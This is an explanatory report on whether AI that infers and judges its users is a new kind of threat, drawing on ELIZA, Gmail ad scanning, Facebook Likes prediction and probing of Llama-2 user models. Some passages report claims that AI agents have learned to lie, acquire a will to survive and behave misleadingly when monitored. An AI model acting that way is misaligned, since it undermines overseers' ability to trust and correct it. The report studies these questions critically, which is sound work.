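# Whether an AI that can observe, analyse and criticise people is a new kind of risk

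## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI systems now talk with people individually. A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. From what a user types, a chatbot can often infer things the user never mentioned, such as a rough age, a political leaning or a bad mood. It can also give the user a judgement of their conduct or character. Some people think these abilities set AI apart from every earlier technology and make it a new kind of threat. Others answer that AI is still a machine even if it can describe its user, and that the danger lies with whoever builds or operates it. Historians, philosophers, computer scientists and defence analysts all take part in this dispute, and they often use the same word to mean different things, with "agent" causing the most confusion.

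### The argument in four steps

The case for a new kind of risk runs like this:

1. Earlier tools hold no picture of the person using them.
2. AI systems do hold such a picture.
3. Whatever holds a picture of a person can find that person's weak points.
4. So AI is a threat of a new kind.

The first two steps are factual claims about machines. A single earlier tool that built a picture of its user would weaken step 1. Step 2 needs evidence that something in the system tracks the individual, since fluent text that would suit almost anybody can also feel personal. Step 3 is a stronger claim than it looks, because a picture can be wrong or too thin to be useful. For example, a system could correctly guess that you are forty without learning what frightens you.

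Step 4 follows from the other three only if something connects the ability to find a person's weak point with exploiting it, and most of the disagreement is about that connection. A family doctor, for example, knows a patient's weak points better than almost anybody, but nobody concludes from this alone that the doctor is a threat.

### The terms

A *tool* is something that has effects only through its user's purposes. A kitchen knife, for example, does nothing until someone wants to cut something. An *agent* is a system that selects and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, University of Michigan working paper, 2025, updated July 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked for a cinema ticket on a given evening. The assistant checks schedules and reviews, considers what the person has liked before,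 and buys a ticket.

*Observation* is taking in data about a person, with or without understanding it. A doorbell camera observes the street even if nobody watches the footage. *Analysis* is inferring something about a person that the data do not directly contain. A neighbour does this when they see curtains drawn for six days and conclude that the owners are on holiday.

A *user model* is whatever a system represents about the person it is dealing with, such as their age, beliefs or mood. People form similar models of each other all the time. A waiter may decide that a couple is celebrating, has money, and would hate to look stingy in front of each other. The waiter can use this model to recommend a wine they will love, or one that costs far too much. Criticism adds a judgement to the model, such as that the couple are show-offs, which the waiter may or may not express.

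Three further terms separate what a system could do from what it will do. *Capability* is what a system can do if directed or inclined to. *Propensity* is how likely it is to do something of its own accord in given circumstances. *Access* is the data, permissions and channels through which it can affect the world. A locksmith has the capability to open most front doors but, in nearly every case, no propensity to open one uninvited. To open yours, the locksmith would also need access, meaning your address and a few minutes at the door.

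A *threat* is a source of possible harm. Assessing one means looking at capability, access, and either the system's propensity to cause harm or the intention of whoever directs it. A system with no such propensity can still be part of a threat if the person directing it intends harm, just as an honest locksmith can be when a violent man claims to have lost his key and hires him to open his former wife's door.

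European regulators make similar distinctions. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice requires AI companies to consider a model's propensities and "affordances", a legal term for roughly what access means, as well as its capabilities. Engineers can also adjust these things separately. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat a system's independence from its user as a design decision, separate from its capability. In their example, a program with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools can stop to ask its user for guidance. By the same reasoning, a developer could build an AI that reads people very well and still require a person's approval before it acted on what it read.

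### Two meanings of "different in kind"

In step 4, "a new kind" can mean either a new mechanism or an old one that has become cheap or accurate enough to have different effects. X-rays were a new mechanism because they showed the bone inside a living arm, which no improvement in ordinary lenses could have done. The printing press is an example of the second meaning. A scribe could have copied by hand anything it printed, but the fall in cost changed who owned books.

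AI could be new in the first sense when compared with other tools, but only in the second when compared with people. Con artists, interrogators and salesmen have always studied individuals for their weak points. A machine that did what a con artist does would be using an old mechanism, but a con artist needs years of practice and can work on only a few victims at once. The two kinds of newness call for different remedies. If AI makes an old mechanism easier to use on many people, existing fraud and privacy law may already cover it but have too few people to enforce it. A new mechanism might fall outside that law altogether, because the people who drafted it didn't anticipate it.

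### Capability times intent

Defence analysts have long used a rule of thumb that threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on the Cold War arms race. Singer's version was:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, so reducing either to zero removes it. Singer proposed reducing capability by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. According to Greenhough, the Cold War ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

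The words "perception" and "estimated" matter because the formula multiplies two guesses. The guess about intent is usually worse, because an analyst can count missiles but has to infer what a government means to do with them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for AI. Suppose we rate a system's capability to exploit people's weak points from 0 to 10, and its intent to do so from 0 to 1. If nobody is sure of the intent, and there are nine chances in ten that it is 0 and one in ten that it is 0.5, the average intent is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0 if everyone knew the intent to be 0.

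| Capability | Threat if intent is known to be 0 | Threat if intent is unknown (average 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 |

If intent is unknown, every gain in capability raises the threat in proportion, but if intent is known to be zero, the threat stays at zero however much capability grows. Two people who make different assumptions about a system's intent can therefore watch it improve and disagree about whether to worry, even though neither has miscalculated.

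The figure of 0.4 also cannot be the true value, which at capability 8 is either 0 or 4. It only measures the observer's ignorance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call risks of this type "speculative" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the term when it is uncertain whether the real risk is zero and more observation could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misbehaviour by AI in the same class.

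The comparison makes measurement look easier than it is. An asteroid's orbit doesn't change when someone observes it, but a propensity depends on circumstances, which may include the test itself. Chai and Railton point out that existing language models have produced misleading behaviour in response to attempts to monitor them. A new model also needs new measurements. An estimate of zero intent is therefore harder to justify for an AI system than the formula suggests, though that is no reason to assume the estimate must be high.

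Some political philosophers would object to the formula for a different reason. They hold that living under someone's unchecked power is a wrong even if that power is never used. They call this domination.

### Two routes to harm

In Singer's account, intent belongs to governments. With an AI system, it could come from the system itself, which may have a propensity to use what it has inferred about a person, or from someone who directs the system to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first case misalignment, by which they mean an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user. They call the second case misuse.

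Their example of misuse happens to involve analysing people. An attacker wants to trick an employee of a large company with a fraudulent email, and has an AI system scan social media profiles for personal details, pick out promising targets and write each one a tailored message. None of these tasks is malicious on its own, and the model that writes the email cannot distinguish a marketing department's request from a thief's. A model with no propensity to harm anyone could therefore still help the thief.

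Narayanan and Kapoor say a model could more easily judge a user's intent if it had extensive access to the user's personal information. They advise against this because it breaks the security rule of giving each component only the access it needs, and because it creates a new store of private data to steal. The four-step argument leaves out the complication that a more detailed user model, which might help a system refuse a thief, would itself be worth stealing.

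To fit AI, the formula therefore needs access as a third factor, and its "intent" has to cover both the system's own propensity and the intentions of the people who might direct it. Suppose the system with capability 8 has full access (a value of 1), and tests have somehow proved that its own propensity is 0. If the people who might direct it still have an average intention of 0.05, the threat is 8 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.4, the same as before. The proof does not lower the threat because people could still use the system to do harm. Halving the access would reduce the threat to 0.2.

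Different remedies act on different factors. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly trust defences outside the model, such as email filters and browser protections, which limit what any system can reach. Designs called "tool AI" and "Scientist AI" are meant to address propensity, with systems that understand things without pursuing goals. Chai and Railton think the greatest threat for now may come from how people design, train, use and misuse AI, more than from AI agents as such.

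### Is AI a tool or an agent?

The best-known argument that AI is a new kind of risk comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. At Davos in January 2026, he said of AI that "it is not just another tool. It is an agent" (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). The owner of a knife decides whether it cuts salad or kills somebody, he said, but AI is a knife that makes this decision by itself. He had drawn the same contrast in a 2024 interview, Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, where he said that whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, and whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, but an AI starts to make such decisions itself.

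On this account, AI is new because it can make decisions, which doesn't strictly require a picture of the user. That picture becomes relevant when Harari discusses manipulation. He told Gardels that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them, and that it would be very easy for an AI to learn how to manipulate a paranoid dictator. This last claim is a blunt statement of step 3.

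At Davos, Harari made the point with a story that is part myth. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, then noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. The mercenaries observe their employers, analyse them and find the weak point. It is easy to understand why an armed band might want a rich country, but an AI's motive has to be shown. Harari asserted that AI agents can acquire a will to survive and have already learned to lie, but he described no experiment. In the terms above, these are claims about capability and propensity, and they need evidence. They could be true even if AIs are not conscious, and Harari himself said there is no evidence that AIs feel anything.

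Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School had already objected to an almost identical remark that Harari made on *The Daily Show*. In *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), she argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that current machines do none of this. She wants people to regard AI as an advanced tool under human control. She rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator because she thinks collaboration requires partners of similar standing. In her view, talk of machine agency takes agency away from people and appears to give it to machines, but actually gives it to those who design and control them.

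Margaryan and Harari disagree partly about what "agent" means. The assistant that buys the cinema ticket is an agent under the definition given earlier but would fail Margaryan's test, and the two results are compatible. Her test does not refute step 3, because finding a person's weak points does not obviously require self-reflection. Her point about responsibility is stronger. She also thinks tools can do harm, and warns that dependence on AI may erode autonomy and privacy and exploit people's attention.

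Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, for different reasons. Their phrase "normal technology" is a description of AI today, a forecast, and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and which a capable system may lack. They would use auditing, monitoring and tight limits on access to keep capable systems from becoming powerful, and they expect organisations to trust a system with serious decisions only after it has done well at lesser ones.

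In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This bears directly on step 3, because if they are right, a good user model gives a machine no special power over anyone. Yet the comparison is with *trained* humans, and hardly anybody has a trained persuader working on them every day. A machine that only equalled one, at almost no cost, would still be different in kind in the second sense.

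The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI changes the labour market slowly, but thinks that capabilities that surprise even AI's developers make it fundamentally different from earlier technologies. They reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that societies should make themselves harder to damage and be slow to restrict what companies release. They concede there that an attacker can do harm with a technology before organisations adopt it, so slow adoption gives little reassurance about misuse. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, so it does not directly answer Harari's argument about mercenaries.

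Chai and Railton decline to choose between tool and agent. They treat agency as a profile across seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and its options
- having goals
- attaching expected values to its options
- choosing between them
- planning and monitoring its own progress
- learning from results that differ from what it expected
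- doing all this without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch scores almost nothing on this scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when dust builds up scores modestly, but they see little reason not to call it an agent. If they are right, being an agent is not what makes AI new, because some household appliances are already agents.

Other philosophers want a firm line between agents and everything else. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent as a system that things can be "up to" and whose next actions draw on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. The line matters to them because people treat agents differently. For example, people whose cat pushes things off tables learn to move their mugs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time were not agents, but thought that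 adding memory and outside tools might produce one. Most AI agents now have both, so their 2024 judgement is a poor guide to current systems.

In the Michigan account, understanding other minds is not one of the seven basic capacities; Chai and Railton list it with the extras that more sophisticated agents have. A robot vacuum pursues its goal without any model of the people in the house, whereas a chatbot might form a detailed picture of its user and do nothing except answer questions. Evidence that AI systems act on their own is therefore not evidence that they understand the people they deal with, or vice versa. Understanding people also has uses other than exploiting them. Chai and Railton expect that an AI's model of other people, if rich and accurate enough, could support communication and lasting agreements, and they argue that an agent will become safer through experience only if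 it can also recognise what harms and benefits others.

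## Earlier tools that read people: ELIZA, Gmail's scanner and Facebook Likes

Step 1 of the argument is that earlier tools hold no picture of the person using them. We can test this historical claim against three systems built before today's chatbots. ELIZA was a program that talked like a therapist, Gmail's scanner matched advertisements to private email, and a statistical model predicted people's traits from their Facebook Likes.

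### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Users typed on an electric typewriter connected to a mainframe, which also printed the program's replies. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he chose this role because patients accept a psychiatrist who seems to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the request.

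In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a young woman says her boyfriend made her come, then types "He says I'm depressed much of the time." ELIZA prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". The script that Weizenbaum appended to his paper shows how it gets there:

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right for words on its list of keywords. It finds one, "I'm".
2. It swaps "I'm" for "you're", which gives "He says you're depressed much of the time".
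3. A rule attached to "I'm" cuts the sentence at "you're", drops everything before it and passes on "you are depressed much of the time" to the rules for the keyword "I".
4. The program tries those rules in order. One looks for "you want" or "you need" and fails. The next looks for "you are" followed at any distance by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", and matches.
5. The program inserts the matching word into a stock sentence, "I am sorry to hear you are ...", and prints it. The next time this rule matches, it will use the next stock sentence on the list.

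A friend would have noticed that the woman was reporting her boyfriend's opinion, and might have asked whether she agreed with him. ELIZA deleted "he says" in step 3, and its rules would have produced the same sympathetic reply to "He never says I'm depressed."

The most impressive line comes at the end. The woman has been talking about her father, who is afraid of everybody, and types "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. Any other input without a keyword would have produced the same question at that point, though it reads as if a therapist had connected the two men. Whenever "my" was the most important keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy of the sentence. It printed the oldest copy in the queue when a later input contained no keyword and a counter was in the right state.

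Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA threw away every input except those stored copies. In this report's terms, the program observed its users but did not analyse them, and it had no user model. ELIZA therefore supports step 1.

Its users felt otherwise. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, typed in a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Others later called the tendency to see understanding in such programs the ELIZA effect.

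Most of this evidence is one man's account of what he saw. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the surviving drafts of the famous conversation. The drafts differ and include handwritten edits, and the paper concludes that Weizenbaum probably assembled the conversation from several sessions. There is better evidence for the program itself. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that an early version of the code, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives and run with the script from his paper, reproduced the published dialogue in all but two places.

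In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested whether ELIZA and large language models could pass for human. Participants exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. They chose ELIZA in 23% of its games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. One participant chose it with 87% confidence, apparently because the real person seemed too hostile to be human. GPT-4o, given only minimal instructions, did no better than ELIZA, at 21%, while GPT-4.5 reached 73% when told to play a young, introverted person who used slang. How human a system seems is evidently a poor guide to how much it can work out about the person it is talking to. People can also confide in a system without mistaking it for a human, since the secretary knew she was typing to a program.

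In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but thought people ought not to give them such tasks. Even when the decisions were correct, he wrote, computers would reach them on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". David Berry quotes the passage in *The Limits of Computation*, along with a complaint from 1972 that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so nobody has grounds to challenge it.

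None of this depends on the machine having any knowledge about anyone. Weizenbaum worried about what people would believe of a computer and what they would then allow it to decide, which the threat formula would class as a worry about access. The four-step argument leaves out this way of gaining access. A machine with no model of a woman can still affect her if she imagines that it has one, and ELIZA's users would have been just as mistaken about being understood if the program had held an accurate model of them.

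### Gmail's scanner and the unconscious reader

Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it similarly counted on people minding a program reading their words less than a person doing so. The service was free, and software scanned messages to choose the advertisements shown beside them. An email about a weekend in Lisbon might bring up an offer of cheap flights. Google told its critics that no human read the mail. In June 2017 it announced that it would stop using the content of consumer Gmail to personalise advertising, although it went on scanning for spam and malware.

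Whether such a scanner has a model of its user depends on what it stores. Software that finds "Lisbon", shows an advertisement and deletes the word does roughly what ELIZA did with "depressed". If it saves the result under the user's name and adds last month's search for a divorce lawyer, it is starting to build a user model.

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, made the best-known case for machine readers while defending the government's collection of data on Americans after the attacks of September 2001. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* on 21 December 2005, he wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer is not a sentient being, so nobody learns anything when it searches messages for names, addresses and phone numbers. He added that the search protects people's privacy,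 because it keeps most of their private data away from any intelligence officer. If he was right, Gmail's scanning did not in itself invade privacy either.

Critics answered within hours. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, described Posner's proposal as mass surveillance of citizens, whether or not anyone suspected them of wrongdoing. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005) argued that the programmes showed how officials will put everyone under surveillance just because they can. These critics were concerned with the people who run the computer. They didn't dispute Posner's premise about sentience, but they denied that it resolved the issue, because an agency that searches everyone's mail for phone numbers this year can search it for political opinions next year with a computer that is no more conscious.

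The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person, and includes cases where dogs sniff for drugs or hardware detects explosives from a distance. A dog doesn't know what a drug is for, but its handler still learns from it what is in your suitcase. Posner's sifting computer was supposed to work in the same way, by finding the messages that an officer should read, so it cannot have been harmless merely because the officer came later. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier also rejects the view that computer monitoring becomes a potential invasion of privacy only when a person sees the results. He was writing after the revelation that the British agency GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images from Yahoo users.

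*Unblinking Eyes*, by the philosopher Kevin Macnish (2012), compares manual, partly automated and fully automated camera surveillance. Human watchers are prejudiced and can only look at so many screens, but Macnish argues that full automation isn't necessarily an improvement on either point, or on the number of false alarms and missed cases. He prefers a system in which software assists a human operator. False alarms are a bigger problem for email because of its volume. If a scanner checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would send 10,000 innocent messages to someone to be read every day. Macnish would rather have a person check what the machine has found, whereas Posner thinks the trouble starts only when a person looks.

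Posner's argument was strongest when computers could do little with language. In 2005 a program could find a phone number in an email, but an officer who wanted to know what the email meant had to read it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has pointed out that the intelligence of an eavesdropper, human or machine, matters because it determines the quality of the information that the eavesdropper flags or keeps. Current software can read a year of an employee's mail and report that she is looking for another job, is drinking again and does not trust her manager. A manager who reads only that report knows what is in her mail even though no person has read it.

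So Posner's premise may still be true of such software, but his conclusion no longer follows. He assumed that private facts reach a person only if a person reads the private text, but software can now summarise the text for someone who never reads it. Software that also acts on its judgement can affect people without anyone reading even a summary. An insurer's system could raise a woman's premium because of something in her messages, and she would pay more whether or not anything conscious had understood them.

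Part of Posner's argument still holds. If software scans a message without storing it, passing it on or changing anything as a result, it is hard to say what the sender has lost. Most people accept spam filters on roughly those terms. Posner also had a point about embarrassment, which people usually feel only in front of other people; they will undress in front of a cat, for example.

### How Facebook Likes predict a person

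Facebook's "Like" button lets users show approval of a band, a film, a brand or a joke. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict things that many people regard as private. The volunteers had used a Facebook application called myPersonality.

The researchers began with a table in which each row was a person and each column was one of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. Only about 10 million of the more than 3 billion cells held a 1.

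A table that empty is hard to use directly, so Kosinski and his colleagues compressed it with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds Likes that tend to occur together. If people who like one heavy metal band usually like several others, a single score can carry most of that information. The researchers kept the 100 most informative patterns, called components, so each person became a row of 100 scores instead of more than 55,000 ones and zeros. Most components are harder to label than a taste for heavy metal.

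The last step was regression, which finds the weights that best turn those scores into a prediction. For age, the formula was:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C is the person's score on one component, each β is the weight for that component, and α is a starting value. With only two components and invented numbers, the formula might be 30 + 4C₁ − 6C₂. Someone who scored 0.5 and 1 would have a predicted age of 30 + 2 − 6 = 26. For questions with two possible answers, such as gender, the researchers used a version that produces a probability. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the people and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times, so each test used only people whose data had not been used to fit the weights.

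| Trait predicted from Likes | People with a known answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 7,000 (including other groups) | 95% |
| Male or female | 57,505 | 93% |
| Political side | 9,752 | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 18,833 | 82% |
| Parents separated before the person was 21 | 766 | 60% |

The percentages measure how often the model can tell two people apart. For gender, the figure of 93% means that, given one man and one woman picked at random, the model would correctly identify which was which 93 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing. This is much easier than picking people out of a crowd.

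In predicting sexual orientation, the model scored 88% for men on the same measure, and 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. With that score, a cut-off could catch 80% of gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. Among 1,000 men, the model would flag 34 of the 43 who were gay and 191 of the 957 who were not, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. That might satisfy an advertiser, but if a government used the model to punish homosexuality, most of the men it punished would not be gay, and they might have trouble proving it.

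Personality was harder to predict than these group memberships. For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the differences between people. Kosinski and colleagues noted that the openness result was close to the correlation of 0.50 between the same person's scores when they took the openness questionnaire twice, although this reflects the limits of a 20-question test as much as the predictive power of Likes. Later work has not improved the figures much. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis of social media studies with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the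 five main personality traits, and another with an average of about 0.3.

The result is unsettling because the Likes appear to reveal so little. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. People can't protect their privacy by avoiding such Likes, because they have no way of knowing which ones are revealing.

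Likes therefore contradict step 1. A defender of step 1 could reply that the person using the regression was a researcher, while the people it described were using Facebook, so the tool held no picture of its own user. But recommender systems and personalised search engines, which Kosinski and colleagues mention as existing services, adjust what they show to the person using them. Earlier technology therefore did hold pictures of its users, years before anybody could have a proper conversation with it.

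### From a profile to a weak point

Step 3 of the argument holds that anything that has a picture of a person can find that person's weak points. Kosinski and colleagues gave an example, though not as a warning. They suggested that an online insurance advertisement might emphasise security to neurotic users and possible threats to emotionally stable ones. They did not test whether this would sell more insurance.

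In 2015, two of them and Wu Youyou published *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, which compared a model based on Likes with people who knew the participants. Participants filled in a long personality questionnaire about themselves, their friends and relatives filled in a short one about them, and the researchers checked whether the model or the friends and relatives came closer to the participants' own answers. The model needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and about 300 for a spouse.

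These numbers mean that a model with 300 Likes can predict how you would describe yourself on five scales better than your spouse can. They became famous, and people often take them to mean that Facebook knows you better than your spouse does. But your spouse also knows things the scales don't cover, such as that you haven't spoken to your brother since the funeral, and that is more useful to anybody who wants to hurt you. The study also measured accuracy against people's own descriptions of themselves, so a spouse who saw through someone's flattering self-image would be scored as less accurate.

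Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, built a business on the idea that such profiles could win elections. It obtained data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose Facebook quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this had affected up to 87 million people. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, boasted of a model that could predict the personality of every adult in the United States, and the company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of them.

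The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, investigated for three years and reported to Parliament in October 2020. The figure of 5,000 data points appeared to be an exaggeration. The company mostly used familiar methods and widely available software, and some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its predictions. The commissioner also found no evidence that it had worked on the Brexit referendum beyond some early discussions. But her office was investigating how the company handled personal data, and did not measure whether its advertisements changed anyone's vote.

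Evidence on that kind of targeting comes from other studies, and researchers dispute it. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues published experiments on Facebook in which advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's software shows each advertisement to people who are likely to respond, so the people who saw the matching advertisements may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to personality. A large percentage increase can also be a small effect. If 10 people in 100,000 would have bought a face cream anyway, a 50% increase means 5 more customers. Changing someone's vote is harder than selling them a face cream, and more recent trials with language models have measured persuasion on political questions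 directly.

In terms of the threat formula, Cambridge Analytica had the intent and, through Facebook, a great deal of access, but its capability remains in doubt. That weakens step 3, because having profiles of millions of people did not clearly give the company power over them. The affair was still harmful, because Kogan's quiz collected information about people who had never seen it, and they lost control of that information whether or not the targeting worked.

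### What these systems lacked

The Likes model could predict a trait only if somebody had already collected data on it. To predict whether a user was about to leave her husband, researchers would first have needed hundreds or thousands of other users to say whether they were about to leave theirs. Even then, the model would have produced only a probability, without an explanation or any way to check it by questioning her. A large language model can infer a new trait from ordinary writing without researchers first collecting such answers.

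ELIZA could ask questions but learned nothing from the answers. Gmail's scanner had the most revealing material of the three, since people put things in private email that they would never "like" in public, but for advertisers it only used that material to help choose which advertisement to show. It could not write to a user's sister or decide to look into the user's finances. Cambridge Analytica's profiles also had no effect until a person designed a message and paid to show it.

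Weizenbaum wanted to combine inference and conversation from the beginning. In the 1966 paper he proposed a later version of ELIZA that would slowly build a model of the person talking to it. If a man said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program should tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced, though Weizenbaum allowed that the man might just be confused. In time it should model the man's beliefs well enough to detect his rationalisations and contradictions. Weizenbaum expected that conversations with such a program would often turn into arguments.

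## Chatbots that infer who their user is

Step 2 of the argument is that current AI systems have the kind of picture of their user that Weizenbaum wanted for a later ELIZA. Asking a chatbot what it thinks of you provides only weak evidence for this claim. Language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they produced an answer, and some decline to name a user's race or gender even when their internal activity indicates one. Researchers therefore study that activity directly, usually with a probe.

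### How a probe works

A language model converts text into numbers called activations and revises them layer by layer before it produces the next word. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, every word or part of a word has 5,120 activations at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Like the regression on Facebook Likes, it computes a weighted sum, which it then converts into a probability:

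total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Each x is an activation and each w is its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and −1. The total would be 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which gives a probability of about 0.88. In a probe for old age, this would be the estimated probability that the user is over 64. To find good weights, researchers need conversations with users whose age they already know.

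An accurate probe shows that information about the user can be read from a chatbot's internal activations, but the chatbot may not use that information or have any model of the user.

### A user model in Llama-2

The best-known evidence for a user model comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Hardly any real conversations come with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an imaginary user. For a male user, the instructions included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the finished conversations, and its guesses matched the labels in 93% of them for gender and 88% for age.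 It could rarely judge education unless the user mentioned it.

The researchers added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to the end of each conversation and trained the probe on the activations at the last word. They held back a fifth of the conversations for testing. On these, the best probes identified age correctly in 98% of cases, gender in 94%, education in 96% and socioeconomic status in 97%. Accuracy generally rose in the deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

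They also tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's last message. A probe's weights define a direction, so adding a multiple of the weights for "low socioeconomic status" to the activations pushes the model towards treating the user as poor. For each attribute, the researchers asked the model 30 questions under opposite settings. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user they were meant for on between 93% and 100% of the questions.

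When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A travel agent might recommend a cheaper flight to a customer who seemed poor, but would not usually deny that direct flights exist.

The steering results are better evidence for step 2 than the accuracies are, because they show that these directions affect what the model writes. They don't show how far the model's activations move along these directions in an ordinary conversation, without steering.

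The researchers then built a dashboard that displayed the inferred profile beside the chat and let users change it. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man who had not mentioned his gender. The dashboard showed that it had inferred he was a woman, which was wrong but matched how it was treating him. When the same man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said this made her sad. Five of the 19 were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, though users also said they would rather see the profile than have it hidden.

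After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about 78% of the time across age, gender and education. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" for every participant would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had degrees, at least 17 fell into the "adult" age group, and 11 were women.

### What the wording gives away

A probe reads activations that the model computed from the user's words, so those activations are bound to contain traces of the words themselves. If imaginary pensioners keep mentioning their grandchildren, a probe can score well by detecting "grandchildren", whether or not the model has inferred anything about age. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg measured how much of the accuracy this could explain.

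Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations without using a language model. Its only inputs were counts of words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, weighted by how distinctive each was.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording only | Chen and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
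| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

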